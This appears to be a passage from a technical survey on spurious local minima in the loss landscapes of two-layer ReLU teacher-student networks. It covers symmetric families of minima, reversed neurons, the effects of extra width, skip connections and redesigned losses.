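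The signs of the output weights matter even for two neurons. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) studied students whose output weights always take their best values. With unlimited Gaussian data and no biases, they found only global minima when the teacher's two output weights had the same sign. When the signs differed, there were local minima where both student neurons aligned with the same teacher neuron.

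### Families of symmetric minima

When the teacher's vectors are the coordinate vectors and the student's vectors are the rows of a k × k matrix W, permuting the rows or the columns of W doesn't change the loss. Applying the same permutation to both the rows and the columns leaves the global minimum W = I unchanged. *Analytic Study of Families of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2021) reports that the spurious minima found in experiments lose some of this symmetry but keep a large part of it.

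In Safran and Shamir's minimum at k = 6, for example, one neuron, w₁, points away from its teacher vector v₁, and the other five are interchangeable. The weight matrix therefore stays the same when its rows and columns are permuted together by any of the 120 permutations, out of 720, that leave the first row and column in place. Its 36 weights take only five different values.

This symmetry makes the problem solvable for all widths at once. The gradient at a symmetric matrix has the same symmetry, so the k² critical-point equations reduce to five, in which k appears only as a parameter. Arjevani and Field treated k as a real variable and solved the equations with power series in 1/√k, starting from infinite k, where every weight is −1, 0 or 1.

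For the family with one reversed neuron, the series begin as follows. Each of the other neurons has a weight of 1 along its own teacher vector and 2/k along that of the reversed neuron. The reversed neuron has −1 + 5.36/k along its own teacher vector and 4/(πk) along every other. The loss is

(½ − 2/π²)/k ≈ 0.297/k.

With two or three reversed neurons, the leading term is two or three times as large. At k = 6, these first terms give a loss of 0.050 instead of the actual 0.025, but the error shrinks as k grows.

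The curvature also explains why the examples start at six neurons. For small k, the critical point with one reversed neuron is a saddle, and it becomes a minimum at k ≈ 5.71. This threshold applies only to this family of critical points, so it does not rule out other spurious minima in smaller networks.

For large k, the eigenvalues of the Hessian at these spurious minima match those at a global minimum up to terms of order 1/√k. When both layers are trainable, k of the eigenvalues are close to zero, because enlarging a neuron's input weights and shrinking its output weight by the same factor doesn't change the network's output. Most of the others are near 0.09 or 0.41, and k + 1 grow in proportion to k. The flatness of the loss around a minimum is therefore not a reliable sign of whether the minimum is global.

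Arjevani and Field also found minima where all of the neurons, or all but one or two, are reversed. The loss at these minima tends to ½ − 1/π, about 0.18, instead of zero. Descent from the usual random starts seems to reach the families with few reversed neurons more often.

### Why the reversed neuron does not turn back

A reversed ReLU is wrong only by a linear function. Let z = v₁ᵀx. A neuron with weight vector −v₁ outputs

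[−z]₊ = [z]₊ − z,

so the student would be exact if its other neurons added z. Each can contribute a little by leaning towards v₁. At k = 6, the five other neurons have a total weight of 1.54 along v₁. Together with the −0.60 of the reversed neuron this makes 0.94, close to the teacher's 1. (A student with a separate linear term could supply z without any leaning.)

Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, call this compensation and argue that it keeps the reversed neuron in place. By the identity above, once the other neurons have supplied z, the reversed neuron has to fit [z]₊ − z = [−z]₊. For a single neuron, the only minimum of that problem is −v₁. As long as the neuron points that way, the loss is lower if the others keep leaning. If the reversed neuron at k = 6 jumped to v₁ while the others stayed fixed, the total weight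 along v₁ would be 2.54. The order-one term alone would then raise the loss to at least 0.325, 13 times its value at the minimum.

The compensation is imperfect because each neuron contributes only when it is active. Suppose k is large and each of the other neurons leans towards v₁ by 2/k. About half of them are active on any given input, so together they add about z. The number of active neurons typically varies by about √k/2, which leaves an error of about z/√k and a loss of about 1/(2k). Small adjustments to all the vectors reduce the loss to the 0.297/k in Arjevani and Field's series. In a wider network, each neuron needs to lean less and the loss is lower. With k = 2, one neuron would have to supply all of z. This plausibly explains why the minimum appears only in larger networks, but it does not predict the threshold of 5.71.

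Simulations with other activation functions support this explanation. A leaky ReLU is also the sum of a linear function and a multiple of |z|, so reversing a leaky ReLU neuron also causes only a linear error. In simulations with 12 neurons, Huang and colleagues found reversed neurons for a leaky ReLU with slope 0.01 on negative inputs. They found none for the error function, an S-shaped curve, although training still ended in local minima. Reversing an error-function neuron changes the sign of its whole output, which a linear function cannot correct. These simulations held the lengths of the student vectors fixed, and the error-function test used only a few random starts.

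### Overlaps and discrete loss levels

Huang and colleagues described the landscape through overlaps, the inner products among all the student and teacher weight vectors. By the closed form, the loss depends only on these overlaps. Under gradient flow, their rates of change also depend only on the overlaps, which gives a set of equations that is exact for every input dimension. Every critical point of the loss must satisfy these equations. They also describe stochastic gradient descent with fresh data in high dimensions when the step size is very small.

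With 17 student and 17 teacher neurons, there are still 442 unknown overlaps. In simulations, the student neurons fell into two groups, aligned and reversed, with nearly equal overlaps within each group. Assuming exact equality leaves 11 equations in 11 unknowns for each number of reversed neurons. Huang and colleagues solved these equations numerically and calculated the loss of each solution.

They then ran gradient flow from 10,000 random starts with an orthonormal teacher. The final losses clustered at separate levels that matched the predicted values. Arjevani and Field's series explain the levels, because each reversed neuron adds about the same amount to the loss and the number of reversed neurons is a whole number. When Huang and colleagues used random teacher vectors in 196 to 784 dimensions, the levels widened but stayed centred on the same values.

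The table shows where the runs ended for k = 17.

| Reversed neurons | n = 17 | n = 18 | n = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0% |

At matched width, the most common outcome is two reversed neurons. The number of minima partly explains this. For every global minimum there are 17 minima with one reversed neuron, 136 with two and 680 with three. Dividing the percentages by these counts shows that each additional reversed neuron makes any particular minimum about eight times less likely, but the number of minima at first grows by a larger factor.

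With one extra neuron, no run ended with exactly one reversed neuron, and Huang and colleagues could not find a stable solution of that kind. Minima with two or more reversed neurons remained. The extra neuron has nonzero weights in these minima, so they are not just the old minima with an unused neuron added.

This seems to conflict with *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani and Field, 2022), which found that, with one extra neuron, a family that treats one teacher vector differently from the rest still has minima from k = 8 onward. The difference may come from how one counts. In Safran and Shamir's example with k = 8 and n = 9, two student neurons point away from the same teacher vector, so one exceptional teacher vector corresponds to two reversed student neurons.

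The figure for n = 19 is uncertain. In a second table, Huang and colleagues report that only 77.50 per cent of gradient-descent runs reached a global minimum at this width, and they do not explain the difference. Safran and Shamir found no spurious minimum in 1,000 runs at these sizes, which fits the higher figure better. For n = 17 the two tables nearly agree, and training the output weights as well made no difference, with 13.24 per cent of runs succeeding.

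Huang and colleagues' evidence for stability is also numerical. They added small random changes to the weights at a spurious minimum and let gradient descent continue. The student stayed close to the minimum at matched width, but the same changes led it away after they added an unused neuron. Arjevani and Field's calculations of the Hessian give stronger evidence for the families they cover.

Huang and colleagues argue that compensation requires the aligned neurons to change length, so these minima cannot exist if the student's vectors must stay orthonormal. This part of the explanation is doubtful, because they found similar families when they fixed only the lengths, and 14.12 per cent of runs succeeded at n = 17. In Arjevani and Field's series, too, the lengths approach one as k grows, and the compensation comes from leaning. The runs with orthonormal vectors did not converge within 12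 million steps, so they do not show whether the constraint removes the minima.

### What separates this loss from the solvable ones

Permutation symmetry cannot be the cause of the bad minima. One can also reorder the components freely in orthogonal tensor decomposition, yet the overlap penalty of Ge and colleagues has no spurious minima. The ReLU loss with two neurons has the same symmetry and also has no spurious minima at the angles covered above. Symmetry does explain why the bad minima come in families, and it makes them easier to calculate.

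Interaction between neurons is necessary for spurious minima but not sufficient. Proofs show that a single neuron has none, and neither do neurons with separate inputs. They also show that two interacting neurons have none under Li and colleagues' conditions, and that the columns of U in matrix recovery interact without creating spurious minima.

The student's neurons also need interaction to learn different things. Li and colleagues proved this for unit teacher vectors with equal angles of at most 90 degrees between them. If one drops the terms g(wᵢ, wⱼ) from the loss and fixes the student's vectors at length one, the loss is lowest only when every student vector points in the teacher's average direction.

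The squared error is also part of the problem. Least squares has spurious minima for orthonormal tensors of order three, and Ge and colleagues proved that a specially designed loss for ReLU networks has none. But matrix sensing uses the squared error and has a benign landscape when RIP holds with δ < ½, so least squares produces spurious minima only in combination with certain models. The ReLU minima differ from the earlier tensor example, in which no vector has any weight along the missing component. In the ReLU minima, a neuron lies close to the right line but points in the wrong direction along it.

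In the expansion into tensor losses, reversing a vector leaves every even-order tensor unchanged, so −v₁ fits those terms as well as v₁ does. The odd-order terms from order 3 up would differ, but they have zero weight in the ReLU loss. The reversal therefore affects only the first-order term, which depends only on the sum of the student's vectors. The other neurons can correct that sum by tilting, but this worsens the fit at the even orders.

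The expansion and the effect of reversing a vector are proved, but the claim that the conflict between order one and the even orders creates the minima is an interpretation. Ge and colleagues found that training recovered the teacher when the student contained only orders two and four. This is consistent with the interpretation and shows that fitting several orders at once is not always a problem.

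This also suggests that the four solvable problems share a sign symmetry. In their basic forms, reversing a vector turns one correct answer into another, as with x* and −x* in phase retrieval. A network of neurons that output |z| would have the same property, with 2ᵏ equally good choices of sign for each ordering of the neurons. Because [z]₊ = ½|z| + ½z, the linear term ½z in the ReLU makes all but one of these choices wrong, but there are still local minima near some of the wrong ones. The reversed neurons would then be left over from a broken sign symmetry, much like the shifted pulses in blind deconvolution.

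This account fits the known families, but no one has proved that it covers every spurious minimum of F. Arjevani and Field suspect that for orthonormal teachers, every spurious minimum without flat directions keeps some of the permutation symmetry, but this is also unproved.

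## What wider students and changed models restore

After seeing how much one or two extra student neurons helped, Safran and Shamir made a second conjecture, that F might have no bad local minima once n is sufficiently larger than k. This does not hold for all teachers. In October 2026, *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections* gave a three-neuron teacher for which spurious minima exist at every student width from three upwards. The question is still open for orthonormal teachers. Changes to the model or the loss have led to firmer guarantees, each under its own conditions.

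### Splitting a neuron

The simplest way to widen a student without changing its output is to split one neuron w into two parallel neurons, αw and (1 − α)w. A critical point remains a critical point after the split. Whether a minimum remains a minimum depends on what happens when the two parts turn away from each other. Suppose they become ½w + tz and ½w − tz, where z is perpendicular to w and t is small. Their combined output is

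[wᵀx]₊ + [t|zᵀx| − ½|wᵀx|]₊.

The second term is never negative, and it is nonzero only for inputs near the hyperplane wᵀx = 0, where the neuron switches on. Turning the parts away from each other therefore raises the student's output only near that hyperplane. If the student's output there is too low on average for some z, with inputs weighted by (zᵀx)², the loss falls and the split turns the minimum into a saddle. If the output is too high for every z, the loss rises and the point remains a minimum.

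Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020) proved in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* that, for orthonormal teachers, a spurious minimum has at least one neuron whose split produces a saddle if n ≤ k before the split and the lengths of the student vectors add up to at most k. The second condition means that the student's average output is no higher than the teacher's, since a neuron's average output is proportional to the length of its vector.

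They could not prove that every minimum satisfies this condition. Their best general bound on the total length is kn instead of k. They therefore tested the condition at every matched width from 6 to 100, with 500 runs from standard random starts and 100 from very large starting weights. Every minimum they found satisfied it, usually with a total slightly below k. At the six-neuron minimum described earlier, the lengths add up to 5.98. Splitting any one neuron at any of these minima would produce a saddle.

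This helps explain why a little extra width makes training easier, but it does not prove Safran and Shamir's second conjecture. The theorem covers only points that come from splitting a neuron in a narrower student, and a wider student can also have minima that do not come from splitting.

### The landscape around the solutions

Extra width can make the loss nonconvex near its global minima. When the student and teacher have the same width and the teacher vectors are orthonormal, the loss is strongly convex around each global minimum, and its curvature there is at least ¼ − 1/(2π), or about 0.09, in every direction. When the student has more neurons than the teacher (n > k), two student neurons can split one teacher vector between them in any proportion, so the global minima form continuous sets. Safran and colleagues proved that the loss is then not convex in any neighbourhood of a global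 minimum whose student vectors are all nonzero.

The splitting argument shows where the negative curvature comes from. Let two student neurons both equal ½v, where v is a teacher vector, and rotate both in the same direction by a small angle. On the hyperplane where they now switch on, they output zero while the teacher neuron outputs [vᵀx]₊. The student's output is too low there, so rotating the two neurons apart lowers the loss.

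If they instead turn away from each other, starting at the exact solution and moving to ½v + tu and ½v − tu for a unit vector u perpendicular to v, the loss rises only as 4t³/(3π), or about 0.42t³. The gradient is then of order t², so for small t its square, of order t⁴, is far smaller than the loss. This violates the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which is often used to prove fast convergence and requires the squared gradient to be at least a constant multiple of the excess loss.

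Such directions are rare, because the movements of neurons that share a teacher vector have to cancel. Safran and colleagues showed that the loss curves upwards in most other directions perpendicular to the student vectors. They also proved that noisy gradient descent converges when it starts close to a solution, provided a slightly stronger version of this property holds. The stronger version is a conjecture supported by experiments.

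### Which symmetric minima disappear

Arjevani and Field followed particular families of minima as the student gained neurons. The table gives their results for orthonormal teachers and large k. In the last two families, the student treats one teacher vector differently from the rest.

| Family | n = k | n = k + 1 | n = k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all neurons reversed | minima | saddles | no such family |
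| one exceptional teacher vector, other neurons reversed | minima | minima | saddles |
| one exceptional teacher vector, other neurons aligned | minima | minima | saddles |

The extra neurons hardly improve the fit at these points, but they do change the curvature. In the third family, the leading term of the loss falls by about 10 per cent with the first extra neuron and by about 0.02 per cent with the second. With two extra neurons there are at least k − 2 independent directions of descent, and the lowest curvature is about −0.12 or below. One extra neuron turns the first family into a very flat saddle, with a lowest curvature of about −0.0075.

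Arjevani and Field expect less symmetric families of minima, with several exceptional teacher vectors, to appear as k grows, and removing them may take more than two extra neurons. No one has found a number of extra neurons that is enough for every k. The results in the table also hold for teachers sufficiently close to orthonormal ones, with the required closeness depending on k.

Gradient descent from the usual random starts has never found the minima in the first two families. In *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Arjevani (2023) looked for a geometric difference between these hidden minima and the ones that descent finds. Their Hessians agree up to terms of order 1/√k, so Arjevani computed the next terms. These determine the path of slowest ascent, which passes through the lowest point on each small sphere around the minimum. This path can single out one more teacher vector at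 a minimum that descent finds, but must single out at least two at a hidden minimum.

Arjevani does not show that this difference in shape makes descent avoid the hidden minima. Descent may rarely reach them for a simpler reason. In Huang and colleagues' simulations with 17 neurons, descent was about eight times less likely to reach a particular minimum for each additional reversed neuron. If that factor held up to 17 reversed neurons, descent would reach the fully reversed minimum less than once in 10¹⁶ runs.

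### A spurious minimum at every width

The teacher in the 2026 counterexample has three unit vectors in the plane, v₁, v₂ and v₃, at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees. A student with three neurons has a strict spurious minimum very close to these values:

| Student vector | Length | Angle | Nearby reversed teacher vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1.39 | 190.1° | −v₁, at 180° |
| w₂ | 1.00 | 319.9° | −v₂, at 330° |
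| w₃ | 0.60 | 65.4° | −v₃, at 60° |

All three student neurons are reversed. If they equalled −v₁, −v₂ and −v₃ exactly, the only error would be a linear function of x, because [z]₊ and [−z]₊ differ by z. The student vectors would sum to (0.37, 0.37), while the teacher's sum to (−0.37, −0.37). Changes in the student vectors' lengths and angles remove most of this error by bringing their sum to (−0.35, −0.34), but they introduce other errors and leave a loss of about 0.0042. A model that always output the teacher's average would have a loss of 0.25, so the student predicts well even though its neurons don't match the teacher's.

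The existence proof resembles Safran and Shamir's, but a computer has checked every step in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The proof encloses the point in a box that extends 1/50,000 to either side in each of six coordinates. Every curvature of the rescaled loss 2πF is at least 1/16 throughout the box, and the gradient at the centre has length less than 4 × 10⁻¹⁰. These bounds imply that the box contains exactly one minimum, without requiring a bound on third derivatives.

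The loss there is positive because the teacher neuron v₁ puts a kink in the output along the vertical axis. A student neuron could reproduce that kink only if its vector were horizontal, and none of the three student vectors is.

The splitting test extends the example to wider students. On the line where w₃ switches on, the student's outputs at the two opposite unit vectors add up to 2.11, while the teacher's add up to 2.00. Because the student's output is already too high there, splitting w₃ and turning the parts away from each other raises the loss. Dividing w₃ into any number of parallel copies therefore still gives a local minimum. A student with 100 neurons could have 98 of them pointing in the same direction. These wider minima are flat, because length can move from one copy to another without changing the output.

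For w₁ and w₂ the student's totals are too low (1.27 against 1.58, and 1.65 against 1.80), so splitting either of them produces a saddle. Extra neurons help only if they are added in the right place. The three lengths add up to just under 3, so even this minimum satisfies the length condition of Safran and colleagues.

The paper also proves that, with two inputs and positive output weights, the student neurons at a critical point have at most 2k different directions, where k is the number of teacher neurons. Many neurons in a wide student must therefore be redundant. With a three-neuron teacher, there are at most six directions, whether the student has ten neurons or 10,000.

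The theorem covers only two inputs, but the example does not seem to depend on this. Each extra input, which the teacher ignores, adds a 3 × 3 block to the Hessian of the three-neuron student. At the values in the table, the block's diagonal entries are about 0.46, 0.48 and 0.53 and its other entries are at most 0.21, so all its eigenvalues are positive. The splitting test for w₃ has the same sign in the extra directions. By this calculation, which is not in the paper, the minima persist with any number of inputs.

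The theorem does not carry over directly to orthonormal teachers. In every minimum that Safran and colleagues tested, splitting any neuron created a direction of descent, so the resulting network was no longer at a minimum. A counterexample at every width would need a different kind of minimum, which nobody has found or ruled out. The theorem also does not establish how often descent from a random start would end in one of these flat minima.

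### Adding a linear term

The reversed neurons get stuck because they have to correct a linear error. A skip connection, which links the inputs directly to the output, can correct it instead. The student's output becomes bᵀx + Σ [wᵢᵀx]₊, with b learned along with the other weights.

The identity [z]₊ = ½|z| + ½z shows what this changes. It splits each network into a part that is the same at x and −x and a linear part that changes sign. Over Gaussian inputs the two parts are uncorrelated, so the original loss without the skip connection is

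F = F_abs + ⅛‖Σ wᵢ − Σ vⱼ‖²,

where F_abs is the loss of a student and teacher whose neurons output ½|z|. With the skip connection, the second term becomes ½‖b − b*‖², where b* is the vector that cancels the linear error exactly. Whatever the other weights are, b can move to b*, and only F_abs remains. Reversing a neuron then costs nothing, and the three exactly reversed neurons of the counterexample become a global minimum.

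The main theorem of the skip-connection paper covers teachers whose output weights are positive and whose vectors all lie in one plane. It allows inputs of any dimension but requires n to be at least k. Under these conditions, every local minimum where the student's output weights are all non-negative has zero loss. The proof tracks how the correlation between the student's error (its output minus the teacher's) and a neuron |uᵀx| changes with the direction u. At a critical point, this correlation and its slope are zero in the direction of every active student neuron.

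1. If a student neuron has zero output weight, it is free to turn and to grow in a nearby direction. At a local minimum this cannot lower the loss, which is possible only if the student already fits exactly.
2. Otherwise, every student vector at a local minimum lies in the teacher's plane.
3. Within the plane, |uᵀx| depends only on the line through u. The correlation obeys the same equation as the bending of an elastic ring under point forces, with student lines pushing one way and teacher lines the other. In a gap between neighbouring student lines it is zero if the gap contains no teacher line, and negative if it contains one. Its curvature is continuous across each student line, so either every gap contains a teacher line or none does. At a spurious minimum, every gap must.
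4. The correlation is then negative on both sides of each student line. This means that the student's output is too low where that neuron switches on, so two neurons on the same line would separate. The n neurons therefore lie on n different lines, with at least one teacher line in each of the n gaps. For n > k there are too few teacher lines.
5. For n = k, student and teacher lines alternate around the circle. In this case the loss has negative curvature along an explicit direction in which all the student vectors rotate the same way.

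An AI-assisted search found the inequality used in the last step, and Lean checked it. The researchers repeatedly tried to turn it into a readable argument but failed. The proof for wider students does not need this step.

The fourth step shows why a learned linear term rules out the counterexample. In the counterexample, splitting the third neuron did not lower the loss because the student's output was too high where that neuron switched on. With the linear term, this cannot happen at a spurious minimum.

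The theorem does not exclude spurious minima where some of the student's output weights are negative, and it does not bound how long descent takes. The researchers conjecture that the same result holds when the teacher's vectors do not lie in a plane. The first two steps of their proof already work in any dimension, but the rest relies on the order of lines around a circle. Zhou, Ge and Jin (2021) had already proved a local result for higher dimensions, showing that gradient descent on absolute-value neurons converges if the teacher's directions are well separated and training starts at a low enough loss.

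A finite-sample version covers only r-stable minima, those with no point of lower empirical loss within a fixed distance r. If the inputs represent the Gaussian distribution accurately enough for that r, every r-stable minimum with non-negative output weights fits the data exactly. A large enough random sample meets this condition with high probability, but the theorem gives no sample size. It also does not rule out spurious minima with smaller basins, such as those that kinks from sampling create in robust phase retrieval.

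### Redesigning the loss

In 2017, before the conjecture fell, Ge and colleagues had already removed the linear part in another way. They kept the teacher, gave it positive output weights aᵢ, and replaced the squared error with a loss that uses only fourth-order information. In the simplest case the teacher's vectors are orthonormal and there are as many of them as inputs. Apart from constant factors, the new loss is

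Σᵢ aᵢ Σ_{j≠l} (vᵢᵀwⱼ)²(vᵢᵀw_l)² − μ Σᵢⱼ aᵢ(vᵢᵀwⱼ)⁴ + λ Σⱼ (‖wⱼ‖² − 1)².

The first term is the overlap penalty from orthogonal tensor decomposition, weighted by the aᵢ. The second gives student vectors a small reward for pointing along a teacher vector, which prevents unequal aᵢ from creating spurious minima. The third keeps the student vectors close to length one, so the method needs no constraint.

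One can estimate this loss without knowing the teacher. The first two terms are averages of the label multiplied by degree-four polynomials in x, chosen so that Gaussian averaging leaves only the fourth order of the Hermite expansion.

Ge and colleagues proved that every local minimum of this loss is global and matches the teacher's vectors up to order, sign and a slight change in length. Every saddle has a direction of negative curvature, so stochastic gradient descent with fresh samples comes within ε of a solution in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. A further estimation step recovers the signs and the aᵢ. The student needs no extra neurons, and a more general version of the method covers teachers whose vectors are linearly independent but not orthogonal.

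The assumptions are strict. The inputs must be Gaussian with a known covariance, the teacher can have no more neurons than inputs, and its output weights must be positive. The activation function must also have a nonzero fourth-order term in its Hermite expansion. ReLU has one, but it accounts for only about 1.3 per cent of the sum of the squared coefficients, so the useful signal is weak compared with the rest of the label.

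The theorem also guarantees only slight negative curvature at a saddle. With all aᵢ equal to 1 and the suggested constant of 0.01, the guaranteed amount is at most about 10⁻⁴/d, or two millionths for 50 inputs. The new loss does not measure prediction error, so a low value means little if the labels do not come from a network of the assumed form.

Ge and colleagues also conjectured that the simpler loss from their experiments, which combines orders two and four, has no spurious minima under mild assumptions. They thought this would be technically challenging to prove.

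### Infinitely many neurons

Even if spurious minima exist at every finite width, training from a suitable initialization can avoid them. Suppose a student has neurons pointing in every direction and the gradient with respect to every output weight is zero. The student's error is then uncorrelated with every ReLU neuron. But the error is a combination of student and teacher neurons, so it is uncorrelated with itself and must be zero. At a critical point with positive loss, the student therefore has no neurons in some directions.

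In 2018, Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach turned this idea into a theorem about training. They studied gradient flow in the limit of infinitely many neurons, with the starting weights spread over all directions. Under technical conditions, if the flow converges, it converges to a global minimum. The theorem does not guarantee convergence, and it gives neither a convergence rate nor a number of neurons that would be enough in practice.

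The three-neuron teacher does not contradict this. At its spurious minima, all the neurons of an arbitrarily wide student point in only three directions, which is very different from a spread-out start. Arjevani and Field object that such limits do not explain why even one or two extra neurons help.

Guarantees for finite networks are weaker. Safran and colleagues cite a 2020 result, for a similar loss with a highly symmetric teacher, that guarantees a loss of about 1/d but not zero. When the student and teacher have the same width and d = k, the minima with one reversed neuron also have a loss of order 1/d. Such a guarantee may therefore not rule out learning a student with a few reversed neurons instead of the true teacher.

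### Wide networks on finite data

For finite datasets, the guarantees concern training error, not recovery of a teacher. In 2019, Du, Zhai and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start fits the labels with high probability if a two-layer ReLU network's width is a large enough polynomial in the number of data points, N, and no two inputs are parallel. The proof covers only the path that training takes, so it does not show that the landscape lacks spurious minima.

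In such proofs the weights barely move from their starting values, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. Safran and colleagues point out that this cannot explain how a student learns a teacher. Yehudai and Shamir showed in 2019 that such models cannot learn even a single ReLU neuron on Gaussian inputs unless their width is exponential in d.

Another line of work, begun by Mert Pilanci and Tolga Ergen in 2020, adds a penalty on the squared weights and rewrites training as a convex problem. The convex problem has separate variables for each set of data points on which a neuron can be active. For a fixed input dimension, the number of these sets is polynomial in N, but the exponent grows with the dimension. Solving the convex problem gives the lowest penalised training loss for a sufficiently wide network, without descending the original landscape.

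The 2025 bound on activation regions, described earlier, does concern that landscape, but the width it requires grows with the number of data points. It therefore gives no finite width for the population loss, which has a spurious minimum at every student width when the teacher is the three-neuron network.
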